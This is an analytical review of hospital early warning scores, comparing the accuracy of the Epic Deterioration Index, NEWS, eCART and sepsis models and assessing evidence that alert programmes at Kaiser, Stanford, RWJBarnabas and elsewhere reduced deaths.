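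Even accurate scores face the objection that they favour people who have had healthier lives. Miller and colleagues discuss reserving some ICU beds for people from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients only within each group, a method already used for donated organs. This doesn't require a record of a patient's race, and it would also help disadvantaged White patients. But a reserved bed could go to someone with a lower chance of survival than the next person on the general list, so the plan might save fewer lives.

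## The Epic Deterioration Index compared with other early warning scores

The Epic Deterioration Index, the score in Byrd and colleagues' subgroup results, is one of the most widely used ward scores in the United States. It comes with Epic's electronic record, so a hospital can use it without building its own model. Epic's customers held 48% of US acute-care hospital beds in 2022. For several years, nobody outside the company had published a test of the score. Later tests have mostly found that it ranks patients moderately well. In the largest comparison, it did slightly worse than NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand.

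### What goes into the index

Epic released the Deterioration Index in 2017. It scores every inpatient from 0 to 100 and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) lists its main inputs as the patient's age, five vital signs, seven blood tests, and nurses' records of consciousness, neurological state, heart rhythm and oxygen requirement. The index therefore uses all the inputs that NEWS does and many others.

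The model is fairly simple. Byrd and colleagues describe it as an ordinal logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to predict outcomes ranked by severity. The milder outcome is a transfer to intensive care or a call to a rapid response or resuscitation team within 12 hours, and the worse one is death within 38 hours.

Epic trained the index on more than 130,000 hospital stays at three organisations between 2012 and 2016. It has not published the weights, a detailed description of the training patients or a peer-reviewed account of how it developed the model. A hospital can compare the scores with its own patients' outcomes, but outside researchers can't check the weights for a mistake like the one about asthma.

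The index uses only the latest value of each input, so one abnormal reading can change the score even if all earlier readings were normal. Singh and colleagues found that patients' scores varied widely from one 15-minute interval to the next. They recommend giving more weight to whether a patient has ever crossed a threshold than to the current score. That makes the alert more stable, but one mistyped respiratory rate could then mark a patient as high risk for the rest of the stay.

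### The test on COVID-19 patients in Michigan

In May 2020, Epic (2020) announced that more than 50 health systems were using the index, including 21 that were using it for a total of over 16,000 COVID-19 patients. At one of these systems, Parkview Health, in over 40% of the cases in which a patient needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours beforehand. In the other cases, it presumably gave a shorter warning or none. Hospitals were using very different thresholds, and no peer-reviewed study supported any of them.

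Singh and colleagues tested the index on 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan that spring. The hospital had been calculating the scores since 2018 without showing them to staff. In 103 of the stays (26%), the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

The team chose a high threshold of 68.8 with advice from intensive care doctors. About 14% of patients reached it, and 74% of those later deteriorated, half of them at least 24 hours after reaching it. But the sensitivity was only 39%, so the index would have missed about 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated.

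The team also looked for patients whom a crowded hospital might safely move to a field hospital. Of the 286 patients who were still there after two days and hadn't deteriorated, 19% did so later. Among those whose score had never passed 37.9, 10% did, which is still a considerable risk for patients leaving a hospital with an intensive care unit. Both results may also look slightly better than they would in other patients, because the team chose the thresholds using the same patients it tested them on.

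### The same threshold on ordinary wards

Byrd and colleagues tested almost the same high threshold on general patients at their eight hospitals and found a PPV of 10%, compared with 74% at Michigan.

| Threshold on the index | Sensitivity | PPV | Scores to check per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 63.9 | 10.8% | 8.2% | 12 |
| 68.3 | 7.9% | 10.0% | 10 |

Deterioration was less common, occurring in 10% of stays, which explains part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from how the two teams counted correct predictions. The Michigan team counted an alert as correct if the patient deteriorated at any later time in the stay. Byrd and colleagues checked separately for each 15-minute score whether the patient deteriorated within the next 12 hours, which was true of only 0.7% of scores.

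The AUROC also depends on whether a study counts every score or only one per stay. In Byrd and colleagues' data it was 0.759 when they counted every score and 0.685 when they used the highest score from each stay. Epic originally reported 0.801 using one result per stay. In late 2022 it began counting every score, because it considered this closer to what clinicians experience, and reported 0.710. AUROCs from different studies can't safely be compared unless the studies counted scores in the same way.

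Byrd and colleagues also read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated. They found no case that staff could clearly have prevented, mostly because staff already knew the patient was critically ill or had moved the patient to intensive care for closer monitoring. An alert about such a patient counts as a true positive, but staff learn nothing new from it. Fifty records are too few to estimate how common such patients are, but all the usual accuracy figures include them.

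### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six scores on the same patients, which avoided the problem of different counting methods. They used 362,926 hospital stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system between March 2019 and November 2023. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

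Three of the scores were points tables: NEWS, the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), and NEWS2, a revision of NEWS that treats oxygen readings differently in patients who retain carbon dioxide. The Epic index, the Rothman Index and eCART (a gradient-boosted model from the University of Chicago) were proprietary. The outcome was death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

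To compare PPVs fairly, the researchers chose two thresholds for each score. The lower one came as close as possible to the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 points (about 51%), and the higher one to the specificity of NEWS at 7 points (98.5%).

| Score | AUROC | PPV, lower threshold | PPV, higher threshold | Sensitivity, higher threshold | Median warning, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 42.5% | 11 hours |
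| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 30.5% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 27.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 24.2% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% | 5 hours |

(The PPV for MEWS at the lower threshold is too generous, because the closest available cut-off had a sensitivity of only 44%.)

NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. The gap was widest at the hospital with the oldest patients, where the index scored 0.727 and even MEWS did slightly better.

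The median warning times partly reflect missed deteriorations, because the researchers entered zero hours for each one. Over a whole stay, the Rothman Index missed more than half of deteriorations at the higher threshold, so its median was zero regardless of how early its other alerts came. The Epic index missed 46%, so its one-hour median also reflects missed deteriorations more than late alerts. At the lower threshold, the Epic index missed far fewer, and its median warning time was 31 hours, the same as for NEWS.

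For the staff who answer alerts, the number of patients flagged matters most. At the lower threshold, eCART would have flagged the patient in 73,761 stays, NEWS in 115,301 and the Epic index in 121,471. Each would have caught between 82% and 84% of the deteriorations. Replacing NEWS with eCART would have meant three or four fewer flagged patients per hospital per day, but 66 more missed deteriorations in over four and a half years. At the higher threshold, the Epic index does a little better than the table suggests, because 24% of its alerts were correct when counted by stay, compared with 22% for NEWS. However, it caught 2,271 fewer deteriorations than NEWS.

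### Could the comparison have favoured eCART?

Edelson and Churpek developed eCART and receive royalties from a patent on it. Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, which markets eCART. They disclosed these interests, and the US National Institutes of Health funded the study. The study's design is still worth checking for anything that could have favored their model.

The choice of outcome probably favored eCART. Its developers trained it to predict the same two events that the comparison counted, death and transfer to intensive care, although over 8 hours instead of 24. Epic trained its index on a broader outcome that also included calls to rapid response teams. eCART still came first when the researchers used periods of 12 and 48 hours, and when they counted only deaths.

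The researchers calculated eCART and the points tables afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores had run on live data, which can be late or incomplete. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores. If they acted on a high score and prevented a deterioration, that score would look less accurate, as may have happened with SPARRA in Scotland. Results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and hospitals that didn't, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

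None of this seems enough to explain a gap of 0.087 between eCART and the Epic index. The much smaller gap between NEWS and the Epic index is less certain. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the index appeared to outperform NEWS in two other studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University. The Vanderbilt team counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations, which would favour the index if staff made those calls because of its score. On the present evidence, a hospital can't assume that the index is more accurate than NEWS.

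eCART probably outperforms the other five scores partly because it uses trends. Two of its most important inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other scores includes either. Past readings can help distinguish a patient who is getting worse from one with a long-standing abnormality, such as an irregular heartbeat or kidney failure. The Epic index can't use them this way because it includes only the latest values.

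### The 2026 review and Epic's reply

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines 22 independent tests of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the average AUROC was 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.70 for the readmission model and 0.65 for the sepsis model. The averages were lower than Epic's own figures, and those for the sepsis and readmission models were below Epic's reported confidence intervals.

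Epic replied that most of the tests covered its first-generation models, and that it, too, advises hospitals to validate and adapt its models locally. It pointed to a new version of its sepsis model, which four health systems had since tested. That answers the criticism of the sepsis model but not of the Deterioration Index, a separate product.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, became well known for performing poorly in a study at the University of Michigan. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and 2 Minute Medicine's *External validation shows Epic sepsis model is a poor predictor of sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.63, well below the developer's figure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction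 Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the first model's problems came partly from using antibiotic orders as an input, since a doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection. The second version, released in 2022, uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four health systems that had tuned the model this way.

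| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The old version had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14% on the same patients, so the new one is better. The new version's results also show why each hospital needs its own threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed many of the patients it caught at 14. The AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but an alert was more likely to be correct in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

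Sepsis that begins in the emergency department seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay, which would explain some of the variation. But in the first hour of a visit, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

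Staff would also get many alerts. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, they found one case of sepsis within 12 hours for every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi (2026) likewise found that a locally trained sepsis model had a high false-positive rate, and that its accuracy varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

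By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### How much machine learning adds

At Yale, one machine-learning model did much better than the points tables, but two proprietary scores did no better than the tables, so the label "AI" is a poor guide to accuracy. The history of eCART supports the same conclusion. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained the current version on 901,491 admissions, using 97 inputs. They tested it on 1.77 million past admissions to 21 other hospitals, and then live on another 205,946 admissions.

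| AUROC | Past admissions | Live test period |
|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 (gradient boosting) | 0.834 | 0.828 |
| eCARTv2 (logistic regression) | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| NEWS | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| MEWS | 0.704 | 0.709 |

The earlier version of eCART, which hospitals had used on real patients, was hardly better than NEWS. In the printed results for the largest of the three health systems, it even scored slightly higher than eCARTv5 (0.812 against 0.807). This contradicts the paper's statement that eCARTv5 did best at every hospital, and may be a misprint. eCARTv5 changed both the method and the inputs, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

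All these AUROCs are about 0.06 lower than those of the same scores at Yale, a difference nearly as large as eCARTv5's advantage over NEWS. Much of this difference is probably due to sampling, since Edelson and colleagues drew one random reading from each stay, while Churpek and colleagues counted every reading.

That advantage still helps the people answering alerts. In the past admissions, NEWS at 5 points detected 50% of deteriorations with a PPV of 5.4%, or about 17 false alerts for each true one. eCARTv5 detected 52%, with about 10 false alerts per true one.

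A large Danish study in The Lancet Digital Health came to a less favourable conclusion. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers used 2,080,765 encounters at 15 hospitals between 2018 and 2023 to compare how well NEWS and a gradient-boosted model that also used blood tests and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. They reweighted the records to allow for treatments that might have prevented deaths.

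An earlier version of the study, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, reported an AUROC of 0.932 for the complex model and 0.902 for NEWS. In the published results, the complex model's largest advantage in net benefit was equivalent to 1.9 more correctly predicted deaths per 10,000 across all patients, 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

The figures of 1.9 and 78.1 largely describe the same benefit, divided by different numbers of patients. At Yale, 1.8% of readings had a NEWS of 7 or more. If the Danish share was similar, the gain among these patients alone would come to about 1.4 per 10,000 of everyone. (The parts needn't add up exactly, because the largest gain may occur at a different threshold in each group.)

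Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients. But a NEWS of 7 calls for an emergency response, so staff should already know about these patients. The model could help a rapid response team decide whom to see first, or doctors decide who needs an intensive care bed. It would seldom find patients nobody is worried about, which is what people usually want from an early warning.

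### Why Yale and Denmark seem to disagree

Based on the Yale results, NEWS at 5 points would produce about 600 alerts per 10,000 readings and eCART at the matched threshold about 330, with 57 true alerts from each. If staff think a response is worthwhile at a 5% risk, one true alert is worth 19 false ones. eCART's 270 fewer false alerts are then worth about 14 more true alerts per 10,000 readings, or seven times the largest overall gain in the Danish results on the same scale.

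Much of the difference probably arises because the studies measured different outcomes. About four in five of the Yale events were transfers to intensive care, which the Danish researchers didn't count. Death within a day is much rarer, which limits how many true positives a model can gain. If only 20 patients in 10,000 died within a day (an invented figure), a gain of 1.9 would be almost a tenth of the maximum possible. But a transfer to intensive care partly reflects a decision by staff, so some of eCART's advantage may come from predicting what doctors were about to do anyway.

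The Danish study also tested whether nurses could take fewer measurements. Leaving blood pressure and temperature out of NEWS lowered the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.879, but adding age and sex to this shorter score raised it to 0.908. The researchers estimate that the shorter score would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or the work of 98 full-time staff a year. It correctly predicted 0.1 fewer deaths per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 60.2 fewer among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

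Using this result to save time on low-risk patients poses a problem, because the researchers sorted patients by their full NEWS, which includes blood pressure and temperature. A nurse who stops measuring blood pressure can't be sure that a patient still belongs in the low-risk group. The researchers call for a trial comparing the two scores before hospitals rely on the shorter one.

### Readings that ought to raise an alarm

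Pias and colleagues (2025) found that machine-learning models can respond too little to critical values, such as a dangerously abnormal vital sign, so even an accurate model can fail on a patient who is obviously in danger.

This can happen because extreme readings are rare in the training data. A model built from decision trees splits patients at particular values, so if its highest split for breathing rate is at 30 breaths a minute, it treats 31 and 50 alike. Patients with extreme readings also tend to get immediate treatment, so the records may show that many of them survived, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Data cleaning can add to the problem. Churpek and colleagues treated physically implausible values as typing errors and removed them. This is sensible, but if a developer sets the limits too tightly, the software will discard readings from a real emergency.

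Such a failure would barely lower the AUROC. Suppose that 10 of the 16,693 patients who deteriorated at Yale had an extreme reading, and a model ranked all 10 below everyone else. An AUROC of 0.9 would fall by only about 0.0005.

NEWS always adds points for a dangerous reading, but no more than 3 for any one observation, so a single extreme value can't bring the total to the urgent threshold of 5. The Royal College of Physicians therefore also asks for an urgent review whenever one observation scores 3. A hospital could use a similar rule alongside a machine-learning score. It could also test the score on invented patients, making one vital sign steadily worse and checking that the predicted risk rises. This test needs neither outcome data nor access to the model's weights, so it would work for a proprietary score if the software accepts test records.

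### When patients or practice change

A model trained on past patients can lose accuracy when new patients differ from them. COVID-19 was a severe test for the Epic index, whose training data ended in 2016, but the index still ranked patients about as well as usual. Its AUROC of 0.79 in Michigan equals the average in the 2026 review. eCARTv5 also did better on COVID-19 patients than on most other groups.

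The number of alerts was less stable. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the first Epic sepsis model jumped when the pandemic began, even though hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. The alerts may not have become less accurate, since the remaining patients were probably sicker and COVID-19 can resemble sepsis. But a threshold that produced a manageable number of alerts in February could produce too many for the same nurses to handle in April.

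Changes in what staff record can affect a model's accuracy as much as changes in the patients. Churpek and colleagues note that doctors tend to order lactate and blood gas tests for patients who are already getting worse, so a model can learn to treat the presence of a result as a warning. If a hospital began testing everyone for lactate, the presence of a result would be a weaker warning. During the live test, one health system recorded breathing rates less often than before, yet eCARTv5's overall AUROC was only 0.006 below its earlier figure. The live test covered only 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how the model will perform after several more years.

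Tuning a model on local records, as the new sepsis model allows, can correct for differences between hospitals, but hospitals have to repeat it when practice changes. Retraining can also build the effects of the old alerts into the new model, as the Scottish developers feared. Wong and colleagues checked for one sign of this and found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. All four health systems had used the old version until then, so the earlier rates may come from wards where staff were already receiving alerts.

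## Alerts that summon a nurse or a rapid response team

An early warning score can help a patient only if somebody acts on it, so several hospital systems have set a threshold score that triggers a specific response. In the best-known evaluations, patients did better after the alerts began, but none of these evaluations randomised patients, and the hospitals often changed staffing and training at the same time.

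### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes the Advance Alert Monitor, a system used in Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals. Every hour, a logistic regression model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or having an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Kaiser trained the model on 649,418 hospital stays from 2010 to 2013, and its AUROC is 0.82.

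The model alerts staff when the predicted risk reaches 8%, which produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or about six a day in a hospital with 210 ward patients. This workload is manageable, but the model misses about half of deteriorations (sensitivity is 49%). A hospital that acts at 8% accepts, by the net-benefit calculation, up to 11 or 12 unnecessary responses for each necessary one, which makes sense only if an unnecessary response is a small burden.

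Kaiser limits the burden of alerts by having specially trained nurses screen them remotely, and ward staff don't see the scores. When a patient's score reaches the threshold, a remote nurse reads the record and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the patient's doctor. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the patient and checks that staff complete the agreed steps. The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients.

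After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the system at the other 19 between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals with the most expected deteriorations went first, in random order, and Kaiser scheduled the rest based on practicality and geography. Escobar and colleagues also calculated scores for earlier patients, so they could compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals using the system to patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals that did not yet have it.

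Of 548,838 ward stays, 43,949 included a score above the threshold. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients with the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of those without it. The table shows the results adjusted for illness, time trends and differences between hospitals. A ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the programme.

| Ratio, with programme to without (95% interval) | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who never did |
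|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| ICU admission within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Rate of leaving hospital | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 3.8 deaths per 100 patients who reached the threshold, which is 3.0 deaths prevented per 1,000 among all ward patients.

### How much of Kaiser's improvement came from the alerts?

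ICU admissions fell by 9% among patients who triggered alerts and by 6% among those who didn't. The remote nurses never called anyone about patients without alerts, so something else was probably reducing the use of intensive care across these hospitals. The result for deaths is more convincing, because deaths hardly changed among patients without alerts. But a general improvement in the care of very ill ward patients would also reduce deaths mainly among those who triggered alerts.

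Deaths fell at all 19 hospitals. At the first six to start, they fell from about 21% of patients above the threshold to 16%. At the last six, which had the programme for between six weeks and three and a half months, they fell from about 20% to 11%. The larger fall at the last six is also puzzling, because a new programme seldom works best in its first weeks.

Incomplete follow-up may explain part of this. The analysis counted patients with missing outcomes as alive, and the longest follow-up, 3.6 years, equals the length of the study period. If follow-up stopped on the last day of the study, some patients who triggered alerts in February 2019 died after that but were counted as survivors. By then every hospital had the programme. That month would make up roughly 7% of the programme's patients, so the effect would be small overall but much larger for the last six hospitals.

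It is also unclear what the staff did differently. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant change in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often they changed care directives, such as orders about resuscitation. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral. Staff may have given the same treatments earlier, which these counts would miss. Edelson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that moving patients to intensive care within 4 to 6 hours of the first signs may improve outcomes. But Escobar and colleagues couldn't determine exactly when clinicians acted after an alert, and they don't rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause.

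### Comparing patients at 64 with patients at 66

At Stanford Hospital in California, software alerts the nurse and the doctor when a patient on a participating general medical unit reaches a score of 65 on the Epic index. The nurse and doctor are meant to meet briefly and go through a checklist. They discuss the likely reason for any decline and check the patient's vital signs, breathing, intravenous access and resuscitation orders. They then agree on any changes to care and on what to do if the patient gets worse. The checklist doesn't require any particular treatment.

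Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, explain how the hospital chose the threshold. They tested the index on 6,232 stays and counted only ICU transfers and rapid response calls that came 6 to 18 hours after the prediction, because a warning less than 6 hours ahead would leave too little time to act. The AUROC was 0.70, which they considered too low for staff to treat a score of 80 as more dangerous than a score of 70. The alert therefore doesn't show the score. Instead, it shows the high-risk group's 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in that 6-to-18-hour window.

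Patients who trigger alerts are sicker than those who don't, so a simple comparison would make the alerts look harmful. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below and just above the alert threshold. A trivial difference, such as a slightly faster pulse, can decide whether a patient's highest score is 64 or 66, so the two groups should be nearly alike except that only those above the threshold trigger an alert. Marafino and colleagues used the same approach at the 25% cut-off for Kaiser's discharge programme.

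Let S be a patient's highest score, and let Y be 1 if the patient's care was escalated and 0 if not. The effect of the alert at the threshold is

effect = lim E[Y | S = s] as s falls to 65 − lim E[Y | S = s] as s rises to 65.

Few patients score almost exactly 65, so the researchers fitted one straight line to the outcomes of patients up to 7 points below the threshold and another to those up to 7 points above. Patients closer to 65 counted more, with a weight of 6/7 at a score of 66 and 1/7 at 71. The gap between the two lines at 65 is the estimated effect.

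Of the 9,938 patients on the participating units in 2021 and 2022, 963 were within those 7 points.

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Rapid response call, ICU transfer or cardiac arrest | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Any of these, or death in hospital | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| ICU transfer alone | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Death in hospital alone | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |

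The estimate favours the alert for every range of scores the researchers tried, but the interval includes zero when the range extends more than 9 points on either side of 65. Among patients whose scores staff couldn't see, they found no significant jump at 65 (2.7 points higher, with an interval from 3.7 lower to 9.1 higher), which makes it less likely that something peculiar about the score produced the effect. Still, a fall of 10 points is a lot to expect from a short meeting, and the main result's interval includes effects of less than 1 point.

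The result applies to patients near the threshold. Of the 771 patients who reached the threshold of 65, only 350 were within 7 points of it, so the main analysis left out more than half of them. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may add little for patients with much higher scores, because staff can already see that they are deteriorating. Patients with much lower scores may have too little risk for an alert to reduce. The hospital could test this by moving the threshold and repeating the analysis.

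The main outcome is also hard to interpret because it consists largely of decisions by staff. A nurse and doctor who have just examined a patient may feel less need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no better. Fewer calls would then mean that the ward team was handling the same illness itself. This could be an improvement if patients came to no harm, but the interval for deaths is too wide to tell.

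### Fewer deaths at 11 New Jersey hospitals

Nahass and colleagues evaluated a programme using the Epic index at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey and published the results in NEJM AI in July 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the evaluation covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The rapid response team was called in 25.3% of these patients' stays before the programme and 37.5% afterwards, a sign that it was working. Deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and ICU transfers did not rise significantly.

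Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began checking the index at the main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted the alerts because they were going off too easily. It settled on green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at 60. The system texts each red alert to the rapid response team's phones, along with the main reason for it. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the patient's own nurse or doctor to avoid delays and extra paperwork. The software holds back a red alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

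The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82. Starting from a death rate of 23.1%, that gives a rate of about 19.8%, a relative fall of 14%. This is smaller than the 18% fall in the odds because odds and risks differ when an event is common. The unadjusted figures give an odds ratio of 0.76, so measured differences between the earlier and later patients explain roughly a quarter of the fall in deaths, and unmeasured differences may explain more.

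The rise in team calls seems too small to explain the fall in deaths by itself. Out of every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more had a call and about 3 fewer died. If the extra calls were the only cause, they would have saved one life for every four calls, with no significant increase in ICU transfers. The alerts may also have brought the team earlier to patients who would have needed it anyway, which the percentages can't show. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study, says in Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that staff now move some patients to intensive care sooner.

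### Other reasons deaths might fall

Several other changes at RWJBarnabas could have reduced deaths. Anderson told Southwick that the programme had shown a need to standardise the rapid response teams and make a full team available at all hours. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from an association of nursing leaders, reports that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths. The hospitals were also completing their move to Epic's record system at the time. RWJBarnabas credits staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. Buying the alerts alone might therefore bring much less benefit, and a hospital might get much of the benefit by improving its rapid response team without them.

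Selecting patients by their score can also produce an apparent improvement. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach the red band and 231 die. (These figures, apart from the death rates, are invented.) Nurses learn about the index and measure vital signs more often, so they record more brief abnormalities. Another 330 patients now reach the red band, and 5% of them die. The death rate in the band drops to 18.6%, although no patient's outcome has changed. Adjusting for illness would remove some of this effect. The number of high-risk patients would have to rise by a third to produce the whole fall, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

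Deaths among all inpatients are a useful check because they don't depend on which patients reach 60. Becker's Hospital Review reports that these deaths fell by a relative 15% six months after the systemwide introduction, and AONL reports a 20% fall over two years. Both figures are simple comparisons over time and are surprisingly large for an alert. Byrd and colleagues cite an estimate that failure to recognise or act on deterioration is associated with 15% of avoidable hospital deaths. If that is right, even perfect recognition would lower total deaths by less than 15%, since many deaths are unavoidable. Kaiser's estimate of 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients is within this limit, at about 5% of deaths within 30 days of admission.

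Deaths in hospital can also fall because more people die elsewhere. A visit from the rapid response team may lead to a conversation about end-of-life care, after which the patient goes home or to a hospice. That can be a good outcome, but it doesn't save a life. Kaiser's result avoids this problem because it includes deaths within 30 days wherever they happen.

CHARTwatch, a machine-learning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, alerts doctors and nurses on the general medicine ward. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports 26% fewer unanticipated deaths after its introduction. The SGEM (2024), which appraises emergency medicine research, notes that the study excluded palliative patients. If the alerts helped doctors recognise sooner that a patient was dying, some deaths might no longer have counted as unanticipated.

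The 26% figure comes from comparing the ward with an earlier period on the same ward. The study, by Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), also included other medical units without alerts, which can show whether deaths were falling throughout the hospital. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 admissions to the general medicine ward and 8,470 to the comparison units.

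Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. On some units the software sent alerts to care teams, and on others it only recorded them. Patients whose care teams received alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die within 30 days. The study compared units over the same period, so a general trend can't explain this result. But with only four units, differences in staff or patients could look like an effect of the alerts. The researchers also had to stop early because of COVID-19.

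Randomising individual patients would rule out most of these explanations. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one such trial, in which Kollef and colleagues sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Patients with alerts had shorter stays, but ICU transfers and deaths in hospital did not change. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it may have missed a modest effect on deaths.

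### False alerts and alert fatigue

At Stanford's threshold, PPV and sensitivity were both 20%. If each stay counts once, the index would catch about 30 of the 152 events in the hospital's test data and produce 122 false alerts, or about four for each true one. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review by Linnen and colleagues in which, on a standardised measure, staff had to assess 4.9 patients to find one true case with a statistical model and 7.1 with a points table.

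The work each alert creates for staff matters as much as the number of false alerts. At Kaiser, a remote nurse may spend a few minutes reviewing the patient's record after a false alert. At Stanford, a false alert interrupts a nurse and a doctor, and the doctor may be caring for 12 to 20 patients across several units.

Staff who receive many false or repeated alerts may start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which frontline nurses largely ignored an automated version of NEWS, clinicians were frustrated by the number of alerts, and neither ICU admissions nor deaths in hospital changed. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how hospitals detect deterioration, cites a study by Kolic and colleagues in which the response to NEWS was inadequate in 25.9% of cases. Staff had also added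 up the score wrongly for 18.9% of patients, a mistake that software can prevent, though it can't ensure that somebody goes to the patient.

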